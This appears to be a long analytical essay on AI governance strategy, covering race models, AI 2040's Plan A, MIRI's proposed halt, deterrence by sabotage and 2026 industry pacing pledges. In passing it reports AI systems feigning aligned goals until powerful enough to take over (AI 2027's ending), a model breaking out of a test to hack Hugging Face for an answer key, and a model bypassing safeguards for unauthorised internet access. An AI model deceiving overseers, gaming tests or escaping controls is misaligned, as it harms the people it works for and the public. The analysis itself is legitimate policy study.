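The time each AI takes to become powerful makes no difference if it is the same for both. Suppose an attack takes about 30 weeks to prepare, a defence takes 12, and the second AI is 15 weeks behind. If each figure has a standard deviation of three weeks, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 28%. With a lag of 21 weeks, the chance is 72%.

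In this model, policies that change the lag can decide the outcome. Merging the American projects removes the close American runner-up, so the nearest rival may be much further back. Forethought suggests the opposite policy of making the leading company sell its competitors models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. The model probably overestimates the chance of a unipolar outcome, because it assumes that the first AI always attacks and that the two can't bargain. It also leaves out retaliation, which has so far kept nuclear powers from attacking each other even without a reliable defence.

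War is the main danger of a multipolar outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AI systems, and that if such conflicts were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single system. A 1% chance of catastrophic war each year adds up to more than 30% over 36 years, so a single system with a 30% chance of disaster at the start and none afterwards would eventually be the safer choice. But a single power would still carry risk after its first year, because its rulers could be replaced by worse ones and, as with Bostrom's singleton, there would be no outsiders to correct them.

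### Open Global Investment

In 2025 Bostrom proposed Open Global Investment, which would spread ownership of AGI whether one company built it or several. The companies would work under their home government's regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Bostrom thinks this isn't ideal but may be fairer and more practical than the alternatives if AGI arrives soon. Other designs share control between governments, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one such design.

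Foreigners who would profit if an American project succeeded have less reason to race against it or attack it. In the two-team race model, if the leader is ahead by 0.3, shareholdings that lowered the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 25%. But the American government could seize the shares once the AI was powerful enough. If foreign owners thought there was a 50% chance of this, their enmity might fall only to 0.45, and the chance of disaster only to 33%.

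Shares also go to investors, who don't usually decide whether their country goes to war. A Chinese pension fund with a stake in an American company might want the company to succeed while the Chinese army sees it as a threat. Treating China as one shareholder would hide this conflict, and the army's view might matter more in a crisis. Foreign shareholders would also have no vote on whether the American president used the AI as a weapon.

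## AI 2040's Plan A: a slowdown written around a wise government

Selling shares to foreigners might make the race to AGI less bitter, but it wouldn't slow the race. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could do that by agreement and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, call this course Plan A. *AI 2040* responds to a common complaint about the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, which described how things would go wrong but not what to do about it.

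### From a forecast to a recommendation

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, was a forecast. It predicts the most likely next development at each step, first year by year and then month by month. AI companies automate their own research in 2027, and their systems then build better successors faster than people can follow (an "intelligence explosion"). In one ending, the AI systems pretend to share human goals until they have enough power to stop pretending, and humanity dies out. In the other, the developers return to a safer design in time, but a tiny group of people ends up controlling the world.

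*AI 2040*, by contrast, describes what Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues think should happen, though in a launch post of the same name (2026) they also call it plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the rule they followed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*: America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably, even if that means trying to thwart America when it would benefit from doing so. The authors recommend the deal but don't expect it to happen, though they do intend the effects they describe after it as predictions.

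The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story because it thinks most AI policies fail what it calls "scenario scrutiny". If a policy's supporters tried to write a detailed and plausible account of its success, they would find it less likely to work than they had thought, or find that it had worse side effects. Supporters rarely do this, since it might embarrass them, so the AI Futures Project started with its own plan.

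In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said he would like to go further and have people play out such plans against opponents who try to break them. His example was a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese one. The commanders dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans would not know the Japanese fleet was coming, but the Americans did know and won the battle.

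This is a good argument for war games, but it also shows how a stipulation can go wrong, since the Japanese commanders replaced a player's move with an assumption. *AI 2040* openly assumes Washington's moves in the same way. It drew on tabletop exercises, which should make China's moves more believable than a lone author's guesses. But its writers still chose each response themselves, and people who did that in Green and Armstrong's "role thinking" experiments predicted little better than chance.

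### The deal and the eleven years after it

In the scenario, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and by 2028 AI dominates the presidential election. The candidates argue over five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as it can |
| C | Slows down by a few months, while staying ahead of China |
| B | Does the same, and also holds China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
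| A | Agrees with China on a slow, open and inspected build-up |
| S | Agrees with China to shut frontier development down |

The next president chooses Plan A, and in 2029 China accepts it. Neither country trusts the other, so they begin with AI chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can control where new ones go. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, then move nearly all of them to sites that the other side can inspect.

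Under Plan A, companies have to publish how they train their models, including the code. Customers' conversations stay private because they run in separate data centres that are badly suited to training. Publication lets outsiders check for dangerous methods and helps weaker companies catch up. It also makes racing less profitable, since rivals can copy any breakthrough. Gan reached a similar conclusion with a model of three companies.

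The two governments then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts. The governments don't yet trust these systems, so they keep them in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Meanwhile the economy grows so fast that governments limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live well on a "citizen's dividend". In 2040 humans hand some ultimate powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AI systems they have come to trust, while keeping control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows the same year.

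Two governments would impose Plan A from the top, but it would create no world regulator and no single project. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did. Kokotajlo wants many companies spread across several countries because a government could nationalise every company on its own soil. The plan aims for a multipolar outcome but depends on one actor, the United States, making the right choice at the start and sticking to it.

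The scenario is much less clear about how the countries would settle disputes. In one episode, they ban a training method because most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it unsafe. A critic on LessWrong objected that the scenario gives a lot of detail about destroying computers but very little about what rivals would do before that. Kokotajlo replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that he would welcome a better design.

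The details matter because influence in a weighted vote can be out of proportion to voting weight. Suppose votes were allocated by computing power. According to figures that Forethought takes from the project, America starts with about 80% of the world's computing power, China with 8% and everyone else with 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. America can outvote the other two combined at first, but by 2040 any two of the three can outvote the third, so China has as much influence as America with little more than half the computing power. This treats "everyone else" as a single voter, however. If those countries split into two equal blocs, America would need only one partner to win, and the other three voters could beat it only by voting together.

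### What the authors think the chances are

The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, each of them puts the chance between 3% and 15%, and the project estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. One of the plan's co-authors, in *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, rounds the 48% to 50%. The 80,000 Hours interview gives a range of 5% to 20% for adoption, but that also covers "something like" Plan A. Kokotajlo's own estimate rose from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for an answer key.

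A 48% chance of failure leaves a 52% chance that the deal survives. The chance that governments both adopt it and keep it in good order for ten years is then

- 0.03 × 0.52, or about 1.6%, for the most pessimistic author;
- 0.15 × 0.52, or about 7.8%, for the most optimistic.

This assumes that the 48% applies only to worlds where governments have adopted the deal, and that a seriously impaired deal counts as a failure. It also assumes that the deal would be equally durable however it came about, though one signed after a terrifying accident might last longer than one a president forced through by a single vote. If the risk of failure is constant, it is about 6.3% a year, which gives the deal a 49% chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040.

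The deal could survive and still turn out badly. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A. Multiplying that risk into the odds of the deal surviving would probably count some failures twice, because some of those catastrophes would begin with the deal collapsing.

Cheating is another risk. Alexander says the team thinks it could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and 80,000 Hours says about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The co-author reports a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power.

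These percentages are reassuring partly because they are shares of the world total. If China starts with 8% of the world's computing power, a secret project with 0.5% has about one sixteenth of China's total. Alexander applies the 98.5% to China's chips, but if all the missing 1.5% were Chinese, the inspectors would have failed to find nearly a fifth of China's chips.

China's chips are also the hardest to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of its total, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Sales records identify the first buyer, who may have resold the chips. Inspectors could still find many of them in large data centres, but even if Beijing wanted to declare them all, it would first have to find out what its companies and their middlemen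 had bought.

A secret project might still be too small to win. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *introduction for and reactions to plan a* estimates that it would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. But it could use published research. The co-author thinks there is about a 20% risk that a secret project overtakes the open ones or is on course to, and considers the collapse of the deal the bigger danger.

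### Terms that both governments could accept

Alexander says China might agree because its leaders have their own worries about AI and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. Dave Friedman objects that the terms that would attract Beijing, access to American research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would least want to give. He adds that China would see a deal that kept America firmly ahead as containment. He concludes that a common danger doesn't produce a bargain, and that inspections can't help if one side dislikes the terms.

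A small calculation shows when he is right. Suppose a race ends in disaster for everybody with probability r, and otherwise one country wins everything. America thinks it would win 80% of the time and China thinks it would win 40% of the time. (These add up to more than 100% because both are optimistic, as rivals often are.) A deal avoids the disaster and divides the prize. America will accept a share of at least 0.8(1 − r), and China a share of at least 0.4(1 − r), so they can agree only if

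0.8(1 − r) + 0.4(1 − r) ≤ 1, which is the same as r ≥ 1/6.

If both governments put the risk at 10%, America wants at least 72% and China at least 36%, so no division will satisfy both. At 50%, they want only 40% and 20%, which leaves plenty to bargain over. A shared danger can produce a bargain, but only if both governments think it is large enough. Friedman would add that China's leaders might understand the risk perfectly well and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control. In the example, that preference raises the share China demands. There is room for this increase if both governments put the risk at 50%, but almost none at 20%.

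The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Plan A deserves serious study but doesn't endorse it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he concedes that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but argues that advanced AI would create so much wealth that both sides would have a lot to gain from a deal. He adds that peace treaties often contain concessions that had looked impossible. Like Aschenbrenner, he points to the pandemic as a time when governments suddenly changed course.

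Another LessWrong objection is that China may not think it is losing. It is ahead of America in areas such as batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and its leaders may not believe that an American lead of several months in AI would be fatal. Kokotajlo answered that if China did catch up, America would have more reason to want a deal. This is true, but both governments have to want a deal at the same time. That is most likely when both fear losing, and America may not become more afraid as China becomes more confident, or the other way round.

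### Washington and Beijing from the inside

The calculation above assumes each country has a single view of its chances, and Friedman's other main complaint is that *AI 2040* treats countries this way throughout. Its alarmed president picks a plan, gets the AI companies to comply and commits the country for more than a decade. In reality, private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear the companies' objections, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent, so the president would have to win Putnam's domestic game as well as the foreign one. There would also be two more presidential elections before 2040. If the deal had an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would have only a 64% chance of surviving both, even if China never reconsidered.

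Friedman argues that Plan A gives America and China each other's strengths. China is good at directing companies and building quickly, but bad at letting outsiders audit it. America has independent courts and experts but struggles to direct companies. In the scenario, America gains Chinese-style command over industry, and China becomes as open as America.

He also thinks the plan treats other countries as locations and overlooks their interests. It puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them. Canadians might object to hosting data centres that could be attacked, though Mowshowitz doesn't consider Canada an especially hard part of the problem if the money is good enough. But Canada matters to Plan A mainly because the United States could attack the data centres there, which is a strange reason to give voters.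 The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make chips or the machines that produce them, and would want something in return for their help.

Tóth Csaba, a reader of the launch post, pointed out that Plan A leaves out the possibility of a president taking over the AI companies if voters come to hate and fear them. Tóth doubted that the US government could have a deal with China while private owners remained in charge of the technology. A takeover would make the US more like a single actor and the deal easier to carry out, but it would also create the concentration of power that Plan A is supposed to prevent.

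Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the project paid to criticise drafts, draws a more hopeful conclusion from domestic politics. He expects AI to disrupt both countries long before superintelligence arrives. Republicans will fear censorship by AI companies, Democrats will fear the billionaires who own them, and the Chinese Communist Party will fear losing control of its people. Leaders with these worries may want to slow down regardless of what the other country does. Ngo notes that American politics was full of fights over civil rights and Vietnam even at the height of the Cold War, and that America could have raced the Soviet Union much harder if it had been united.

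On this view, talk of a race with China is partly self-fulfilling, and *AI 2040* reinforces it by assuming distrust from the start. Ngo thinks an agreement would last longer if it grew out of each country's existing laws. He also warns that leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to gain more control at home.

Mowshowitz thinks Washington would ignore a scenario that left out the distrust between America and China. He agrees that America isn't running an all-out national race. It lets its companies move as fast as they can, and people dismiss proposals to slow them down by saying China would win. This partly supports Ngo, because it means much of the speed comes from companies competing with each other.

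Kokotajlo has conceded much of this. He told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks domestic regulation may be easier to get and would make a deal more likely, and that Ngo may be right about the language of racing. He told 80,000 Hours that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since Chinese developers largely build on American progress. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, lists a "domestic-first" version among the scenarios he would like someone to write, and admits that American government is outside the team's expertise.

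Ngo's argument is a useful exception to the idea that adding actors to a scenario makes cooperation look harder. A divided country may be a worse treaty partner, but it may also develop AI more slowly. The argument's weakness is that the same divisions could speed up development. Politicians who fear AI companies may also want their money, and a party leadership that fears its people may want better AI to watch them.

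### A recommendation with long odds

Friedman accepts that *AI 2040* isn't a forecast, but objects that a scenario can't "stress-test" a policy if it assumes the political change on which the policy depends. In a related complaint, Ngo calls the scenario an "optimistic forecast" in which readers can't tell whether the authors want something, such as handing power to AI systems in 2040, or merely think nothing better is achievable. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover. He also suggested removing the dates after the deal so that people wouldn't remember 2040 as a target.

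Mowshowitz replies that any story about the future has to choose one path, and that a scenario in which nothing unlikely happens would itself be very unlikely. He would keep the dates because critics would complain if there were none. He also quotes Kokotajlo's view that people should recommend what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

This is a fair defence of the low odds. A doctor can recommend a treatment without predicting that the patient will follow it, but the doctor also has to know what happens to patients who start it and then stop, as many will. AI 2040 gives Plan A about an even chance of failing within ten years, so its advice depends heavily on what happens if the plan fails. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, argues that the plan would still be useful if governments carried it out only partly or badly. The strongest evidence against this comes from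 the computers that the deal would allow countries to build.

### If the deal breaks

Plan A slows software progress but lets computing power keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, uses the project's figures to estimate that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as at the start of the deal, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. If the deal then broke down, companies could use all that computing power to automate AI research. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take much less time.

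How much sooner depends on how far research speeds up with each tenfold increase in computing power. Davidson uses a factor of five, which he attributes to the project. Kokotajlo told Lawfare three. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut would slow things down by a factor of six, and if the same holds for increases, the results are:

| Speed-up per tenfold increase | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
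|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |

Nobody has tested these factors over such a large range, but even the lowest factor leaves governments less than a week to respond in 2040. A country that feared that its rival might break the deal would be tempted to break it first.

AI 2040's Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this problem, which is why it puts data centres in Mongolia and Canada. Each side could also shut down the other's new chips remotely. If the deal broke down, both would lose the computers they had built under it and fall back on a reserve about as large as what they had before. Kokotajlo argues that if war threatened, the two countries might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that shutting the chips down remotely would be less likely to start a world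 war.

Davidson doubts that either side would use the switch. Suppose the United States starts racing in 2040, when it has 1.75 times as much computing power as China. If China destroys America's new data centres, America will destroy China's, and both will be left with their reserves. America's reserve is ten times the size of China's, so China would fall much further behind by punishing the breach. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, and lose its own in return. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of both economies.

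Nuclear deterrence has a similar problem, because a country that has suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating. But its leaders would know that an attack had happened, and their own cities would already be in ruins. Under Plan A, China's economy would still be intact when its leaders had to decide, and the evidence of a breach might be experts' disputed claims about what some distant computers were doing. If destroying the data centres would do China 30 units of harm, and ignoring a real breach would do it 50, its leaders should act only if they are at least 60% sure that there has been a breach, and they might not be that sure until it was too late.

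Davidson suggests that governments could let reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat believable by turning each government into a single actor that always does what it said it would. It would also take the decision away from a leader who might notice a mistake or, like Kennedy in 1962, hold back.

The arrangement also assumes two sides. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within America's reach and some within China's. America could then stop a European breach only with China's help, and China might be helping Europe. Plan A is meant to bring several countries to the frontier, so this safeguard would weaken if the plan succeeded.

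Davidson leans towards doing the reverse, at least at first. Countries would stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. They could build more data centres later if that turned out to be safer, but wouldn't want to tear down ones that were already making money. But better software can leak to secret projects, while inspectors can guard a building full of chips. Limiting chips would also leave developers with less computing power for methods that are safer but less efficient. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. Larsen agrees that limiting chips might be easier to enforce, and would like to see a scenario built around it.

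Whether the deal is worth the risk depends on what would happen without it. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* puts the chance of a great future at 20% without a slowdown and 95% with ten well-run years of Plan A. If the deal has a 52% chance of surviving, adopting it makes the chance of a great future at least 0.52 × 95%, or 49%, even if every collapse ends in disaster. Someone who thinks the chance is already 90% without a deal should adopt the plan only if about 85% of collapses would still end well, which is hard to believe given the table above.

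### A full halt, and deterrence by sabotage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, proposes an agreement much closer to Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap training runs well below the size leading companies already use, put all but the smallest groups of AI chips under supervision, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely. MIRI has drafted the full text of the treaty and a series of stages for reaching it.

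The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a halt but thinks it would be hard to sell and might not last. If agreements tend to break down within ten years or so, governments should use that time to get help with alignment from better AI systems. A secret project with little computing power would also find it easier to pass the fixed level of AI capability under a halt than to overtake the open projects that keep improving under Plan A. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to convince themselves of wrong answers. He thinks its best feature is that it might produce enough alarming evidence to persuade leaders to switch to a halt.

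*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead of a treaty on the pace of development. It argues that once states understand what superintelligence would mean for their security, each will sabotage any rival project that threatens it, and that none will try to race ahead because they all know this. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *5 plan a scenarios*, a LessWrong post on other ways to design a deal, includes a version in which countries openly agree that each may take strong action if another moves towards superintelligence.

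| Proposal | Treated as one actor | Where several actors remain |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The United States, which adopts the deal and keeps it; mostly China too | Companies and national regulators after the deal |
| MIRI's halt | Each government together with its companies and researchers | Governments that expect each other to cheat |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Each state, including its private AI companies | Rival states with no common authority |

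These proposals all assume that governments distrust each other, so none treats humanity as one decision-maker, but they do simplify what happens inside each country. MIRI's halt depends most on people obeying their own governments, because a ban on research has to reach individual scientists. The consultants of 1946 already thought inspectors would struggle to track them.

Sabotage doesn't depend on the other side's scientists obeying their government, but it does depend on that government understanding the threat and being able to respond. If a private company makes a sudden advance, a foreign spy may learn about it before the company's own government does. That government could then lose a data centre over a project it had neither ordered nor known about, and might take the attack for the start of a war.

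Mowshowitz describes Plan A's switches as a version of the same idea, but the incentives are different. A country that secretly sabotages a rival may keep its own data centres, so it has good reason to carry out its threat, but also to attack when nobody has done anything dangerous. Under Plan A, whoever pulls the switch expects to lose its own data centres too. That makes a needless attack less likely, but it also makes the threat to respond to a real breach less credible.

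## AI developers and governments in 2026: pledges, divisions and delays

Plan A depends on a president deciding to slow AI down in 2029. In 2026 the heads of AI companies were already asking for a slowdown, and one of them delayed his company's next model. These events partly test the scenarios' models of the world, since a single actor that believed the industry's warnings would have slowed down by months or years, while rivals in a simple race would never have slowed down alone.

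### What the companies promised in September

Calls for a slowdown grew after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Also in July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

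In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did ask. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps, each with its own conditions:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
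- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei thought parts of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

The other leaders responded within days. Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Hassabis called the direction correct but wanted to refine the details (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Altman soon added that OpenAI wouldn't wait for Congress and that pacing was not the same as stopping.

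In a simple race, developers would treat a rival's call for restraint as a chance to pull ahead, so this response counts slightly against that model. But the only firm commitment was to let evaluators in, which doesn't slow any developer down. Amodei had also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally discuss safety. Constantin points out that the European Union cannot grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Antitrust law was one of the things that kept the boards in Critch's production web from agreeing to slow down, whereas a single owner of all the companies would not need permission to coordinate them.

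In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that the man proposing the rules runs the leading company. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank.

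That is a good objection for a single company, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the punishment comes from rivals, who go back to racing when they catch a cheat. Anthropic's evaluators may publish their findings, which could make this threat work even without fines. But they would have to be inside every leading company, and the companies would first have to agree on a pace for them to check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) when he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

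### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will be at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees have moved to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones.

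The prisoner's dilemma predicts that no developer will pause alone, but OpenAI did so in July and again in September, before Anthropic's delay, so the prediction failed at least three times in five months. OpenAI's pauses are easier to explain by self-interest because they followed security incidents, and a company has its own urgent reasons to pause when its models break into other people's systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

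The 2013 race model fits this case better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because its leader gives up part of its lead for safety. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic were 90 days ahead and stopped work for six weeks, it would lose nearly half its lead.

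Anthropic has put off one training run but is continuing its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the delay is slightly longer. If Anthropic loses the same amount of time, that uses up about 3% of a 90-day lead.

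*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of making companies wait before they use new models for research. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, with auditors checking compliance. The company in its example spends 64% of its computing power this way, and the paper considers a cap of 15%.

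| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait after every new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait after every new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion starts about a year later |

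All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project or from other people using its model, so they could all be wrong in the same way. If they are roughly right, the simple race model was wrong about whether a company would slow down alone, but nearly right about how much time the world would gain. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a gain of two or three days is less than 1% of a year. Olle Häggström, a longtime critic of the race, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström changes the 50 to 85 and still thinks the driver should stop.

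The estimate excludes any effect on other companies, which for Amodei is much of the point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this effect a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In this account, competition among many actors makes companies safer, an effect that the gloomier race models leave out. But it works best if Anthropic is ahead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain, because the company draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence to improve their safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

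Investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious sacrifice. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and on the day of the announcement they rose 15.9%. (Many other things can move the price of a newly listed company, so this is only a hint.)

### How OpenAI answered

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and setting shared safety standards so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. They cited OpenAI's September pause as evidence that they were serious. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, says the pause came after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

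This looks more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, because OpenAI says in effect that it would slow down if others had to as well. A shared limit would require a common metric, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from letting models reason at length. OpenAI's figures also came from internal code that outsiders can't examine, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report on essays by Anthropic and OpenAI.

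The leaders also disagree about who should make the rules. Amodei wants American states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. Brockman has given money to Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $125 million. Axios reports that it belongs to a group of political funds that want to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Altman, Brockman and Amodei have all called for limits, but anyone who concluded from this that "the industry" wanted regulation would struggle to predict what it will lobby for.

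### Did the United States act as one?

The US government's actions provided some of the year's best evidence for the single-actor model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the government intervened twice in five weeks in early summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

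*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The government partly addressed the antitrust problem by letting companies that feared negotiating with each other make the same promise separately to the president.

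However, the Accord is voluntary, it doesn't set a pace for AI development, and neither of its deadlines has passed. For now it is weak evidence that the country can behave as a single actor. The evidence would be stronger if all six companies met the deadlines, and much stronger if one refused and the White House found a way to make it comply.

Congress hasn't settled on a position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies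 and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The proposals have so much in common that Congress may be closer to agreement than one would expect from their number, but none of them is law. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until the middle of 2028. The nonprofit METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year ago. A president can act on that timescale and a legislature usually can't, so it matters a great deal whether a forecaster uses "the United States" to mean the president or Congress.

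### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's treatment of Anthropic is harder to fit into a single-actor model. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms. Axios reported that Claude was then the only AI model running in the military's classified systems, and that American forces had used it in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

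In August, a federal court in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the Pentagon had used a different law for each designation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

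Four days after the appeals court ruled that the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a risk, the president signed the Accord, which now relies on Anthropic to help make AI safe. Both events are consistent with a single government that wants safe models and full control over how its military uses them. But that description would not have led anyone to predict the California court's actions, because the court is independent of both the president and the Pentagon. This is fairly strong evidence for using a many-actor model to predict how the federal government will treat a particular developer.

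The dispute also affected relations between the companies. In March, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) linked it to the hostility between Altman and Amodei. Six months later, Altman backed Amodei's plan within a day. Most race models treat enmity as a fixed number, but the enmity between these two seems either to have changed quickly or to have mattered less than people thought.

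### Chinese models in American companies

Many American companies are adopting Chinese AI models, which they would not do if America were one player in a race against China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) summarises a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights, which are cheap and easy to customise. They call this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work.

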